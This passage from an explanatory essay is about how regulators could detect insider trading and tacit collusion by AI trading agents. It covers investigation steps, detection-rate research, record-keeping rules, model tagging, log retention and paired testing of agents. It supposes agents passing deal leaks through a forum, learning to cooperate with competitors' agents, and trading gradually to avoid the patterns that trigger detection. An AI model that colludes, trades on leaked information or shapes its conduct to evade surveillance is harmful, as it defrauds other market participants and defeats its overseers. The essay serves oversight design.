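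Linking accounts is easier. The customer code connects B's fund across its brokers, and each account has its own identifier. Robinhood's requirement that outside agents trade in a dedicated account happens to help, because every order in that account came through the agent. The investigator would still have to learn from Robinhood that the account was an agent's. If a fund runs six agents through one account, the order records may not show which agent placed each order.

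FINRA then gets the names of the people and firms that traded from the brokers and looks for relationships. It asks the companies and their advisers for a timeline of the deal and a list of everyone who knew about it. It also sends them the traders' names and asks whether anyone on the inside recognizes one. This works well for human tips, because people mostly tip those they know. It fails for A and B, because nobody at the bidder will recognize a fund whose agent happened to read the same vendor's forum as A. It would be more useful to ask which *systems* could open the deal file and where each of them could post. A bank with good access controls could answer that more completely than it can list everyone who overheard a conversation.

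If the trades still look suspicious, FINRA refers the matter to the SEC, because FINRA can demand records from brokers and their staff but not from the public. The SEC can subpoena banks, phone companies and anyone else with evidence. With agents, that would include the forum's operator and the company that hosts the model. Evidence can be much easier to get from agents than from people, because agents communicate in timestamped text that some computer has to carry, while two friends can pass a tip over dinner and leave no record. But the text may not be available if a retail customer kept no log or the host deleted its copy.

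In many cases against human traders, one member of a ring testifies against the others in return for leniency. Investigators also lose this kind of witness when the traders are agents, because an agent has nothing to gain from a deal and its account of events is weak evidence. They can rerun the agent instead, but they need the original model version.

The Conversation's *Insider trading part of one in four deals* describes research in which the SEC took a little over two years, on average, to prosecute an illegal trade. The audit trail keeps its data for longer than that, but a hosted model could change several times in two years. Investigators should therefore ask the host to preserve the model as soon as they suspect an agent, before they know whether there is a case. Even with perfect evidence of the message, a US tipping charge may fail because no person knew of the message or was reckless.

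### How much insider trading goes undetected

The SEC brings roughly 50 insider trading cases a year, but we can't tell from that number alone how many it misses. Suppose prosecutors bring cases over 3% of takeovers. That could happen if insiders traded ahead of 20% of takeovers and had a 15% chance of getting caught, or if they traded ahead of 6% and had a 50% chance.

Patel and Putniņš (2021), in *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*, tried to separate the two rates with a method called detection-controlled estimation, which researchers have also used to study tax evasion. It fits two equations together, one for whether insider trading happens and one for whether the authorities catch it:

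chance of a prosecuted case = chance of insider trading × chance of detection if it happens

The method needs factors that affect the chance that someone trades on a leak much more than the chance that they are caught, or the reverse. For example, a deal with many financial advisers has more people who could leak it, while a larger enforcement budget should help the authorities catch whoever trades. The data covered 453 prosecuted cases from 1996 to 2016, 365 about mergers and acquisitions and 88 about quarterly earnings.

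Patel and Putniņš estimated that insiders traded ahead of one in five mergers and one in 20 earnings announcements, and that the authorities detected and prosecuted about 15% of cases. That rate implies between six and seven actual cases for each prosecution. The paper's headline claim is more cautious, putting the number of actual cases at "at least four times" the number of prosecutions.

The merger estimate passes a rough check. If 3% of mergers led to a case, 365 cases would imply about 12,000 mergers over 21 years, or 580 a year, which is plausible. The earnings estimate fails a similar check. Even 3,000 companies reporting every quarter would have made 252,000 announcements over the same period. If insiders had traded ahead of one in 20 and the authorities had caught 15% of those, there would have been about 1,900 cases, not 88. The two earnings rates therefore can't both hold for every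 announcement by a listed company, and the merger estimate deserves more trust.

The estimates also call for care because a larger budget may deter insiders as well as help catch them, so it may not cleanly separate the two equations. Patel and Putniņš report similar results when they use other factors to separate them. They also checked the estimates against the SEC's informal inquiries, and against prices and volumes before the announcements that the model rated most suspicious. These checks support the general picture, but not a figure as exact as 15%.

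In a study described by The Conversation, researchers at New York University and McGill University found a similar rate of insider trading using a different method. They examined option trading before hundreds of mergers over 16 years and found signs of insider trading in a quarter of them. Under 5% led to litigation. But unusual option volume may come from rumors or good guesses, as Patel and Putniņš point out, and some insiders don't trade options. Together, the two studies suggest that a large majority of insider trading before mergers went unpunished, though the exact share is uncertain.

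Detection rates also differ greatly between offenses. Patel and Putniņš cite earlier research finding that authorities caught only one in 300 cases of closing-price manipulation in the United States and Canada. Leaks before a merger are relatively easy to find because investigators can work back from the date of the announcement, but they have no such date when two agents quietly hold back in ordinary trading.

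Nobody can apply the method to agents yet, because it relies on prosecuted cases and lawyers knew of none involving an AI model as of July 2026. Two of its findings suggest that agents would avoid detection better than people. The authorities were more likely to catch insiders whose trading coincided with jumps in price and volume, and a program can avoid causing these jumps by trading gradually. Detection also rose, and insider trading fell, after the SEC began paying whistleblowers in 2010, but nobody can report a tip between agents that no employee has noticed. However, detection also improved as the SEC's resources grew, and message logs could improve it further if investigators can get them.

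### What firms must test and keep

EU rules for trading algorithms, known as RTS 6, require an investment firm to test an algorithm before using it, set limits on its orders, monitor it in real time and keep records of its activity. The firm must also run automated surveillance of its own trading for signs of manipulation. The tests are meant to show that the algorithm works as intended and won't contribute to disorderly markets. They were not designed to find out whether it has learned to cooperate with a competitor's algorithm. According to Ren and colleagues, a briefing from the European Securities and Markets Authority extends the authority's expectations on governance and explainability to trading algorithms that use AI.

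In the United States, the current guidance on how banks manage the risks of their models does not cover generative and agentic AI, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving. SR 26-2 from the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency set out this guidance in April 2026. They replaced SR 11-7, which had been the standard for more than a decade. Under SR 11-7, staff independent of the developers had to check that a model was conceptually sound, monitor it and compare its predictions with actual outcomes.

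The exclusion is defensible. Ren and colleagues argue that the older rules rest on the assumptions that the logic behind a decision is written down, the system's state is just the firm's daily books, and an approved version keeps behaving the same way. None of this is true of a language model agent with its own memory, so guidance built on those assumptions could have produced a lot of paperwork without improving safety much. But the exclusion leaves banks without a common standard for what to record as they start using agents, and bank guidance never covered hedge funds or retail customers anyway.

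Broker record-keeping rules fill part of the gap. US brokers must keep communications relating to their business for at least three years. It is less clear whether this includes every message between two pieces of software, since lawyers wrote the rule with letters and emails in mind. For now, FINRA's latest oversight report only suggests that firms using generative AI should store prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. An investigator of A and B would need these records, among others.

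### Identifying the agent behind an order

One proposal is to tag every order that an agent chooses with the model's name, version and supplier. The tags would help most in clearing innocent firms. An investigator could compare two suspected firms with other pairs that run the same model, and drop the case if those pairs traded just as similarly.

Storing the identifier would cost relatively little. Adding 20 characters to all 154 trillion events of 2024 would have taken about 3,000 terabytes before compression, and less would be needed in practice because the audit trail links each order's events, so only the first needs the identifier. Changing every broker's systems would cost more, and the industry wants a smaller database. A trade group for brokers told the SEC that it was already "unnecessarily large and complex". A more basic objection is that the identifier depends on honest reporting.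 A broker can't verify which model runs behind a customer's outside agent, and a firm that shares secrets has a reason to lie.

A register of agents would be cheaper. An existing SEC rule requires anyone who trades at least two million shares or $20 million in a day to register as a large trader and give their brokers an identifying number. Firms could similarly register each agent once and update the entry when its model changes. Using the same threshold would keep costs down by leaving out nearly all retail agents, but retail customers are the most likely to use the same few models.

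### Keeping the logs

Regulators could also require firms to keep agents' inputs, messages, memory and model versions for a fixed period. These records would be small enough to store. If each of the roughly 30 million daily uses of Robinhood's tools left a 10-kilobyte record, a year of records would fill about 110 terabytes. Keeping every old model working would be much more expensive, and only the company that hosts the model could do it.

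Privacy is the main objection to a central store of agents' logs. An agent's log can contain a customer's finances, plans and private conversations, and a fund's log contains its strategy. Customer names were removed from the Consolidated Audit Trail over privacy concerns, even though its data was less sensitive. PLANADVISER's *Consolidated Audit Trail Revamp Backed by SIFMA, Investment Trade Groups* reports that industry groups still call the audit trail an "Orwellian" threat to investors' privacy. A central store of logs would also attract hackers and people looking for inside information.

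Firms could keep the logs themselves and send an outside party only a daily digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An investigator who later obtained the log could use the fingerprint to check that it was unaltered, and nobody else would have to read it. The fingerprint can't reveal what a firm left out of the log in the first place. Comparing the log with brokers' order records would expose some omissions, such as a missing decision behind a trade, but not a missing message.

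Ren and colleagues propose an "audit sub-agent" to help people read all this. It would work only from records it can't change and cite a record for every statement. That would save a lot of work, but a sub-agent built on the same model as the trader may share its blind spots, so a firm should use a different model. Ren and colleagues leave open how a supervisor could examine many agents at once without relying on any one agent's account.

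### Testing agents together

Hall recommends that firms test their models extensively against each other, which could reveal learned restraint before it reaches a market. Testing all 50 million pairs among 10,000 agents is infeasible, but if those agents run on 20 underlying models, there are only 210 combinations, counting each model paired with itself. A regulator or exchange could run each combination in a simulated market, force one agent to trade aggressively and record how the other responds.

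This would miss restraint that depends on an agent's private instructions, its memory or, as in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pricing experiment, long experience with one partner. Catching such cases would require firms to hand over working copies of their actual agents, and they will object that this exposes their most valuable secrets. They could submit locked copies that return only orders, but the tests would still reveal something about how each agent trades. The testers should also switch off learning during the runs. Otherwise, agents that had never met could learn to cooperate in a test market meant to prevent cooperation.
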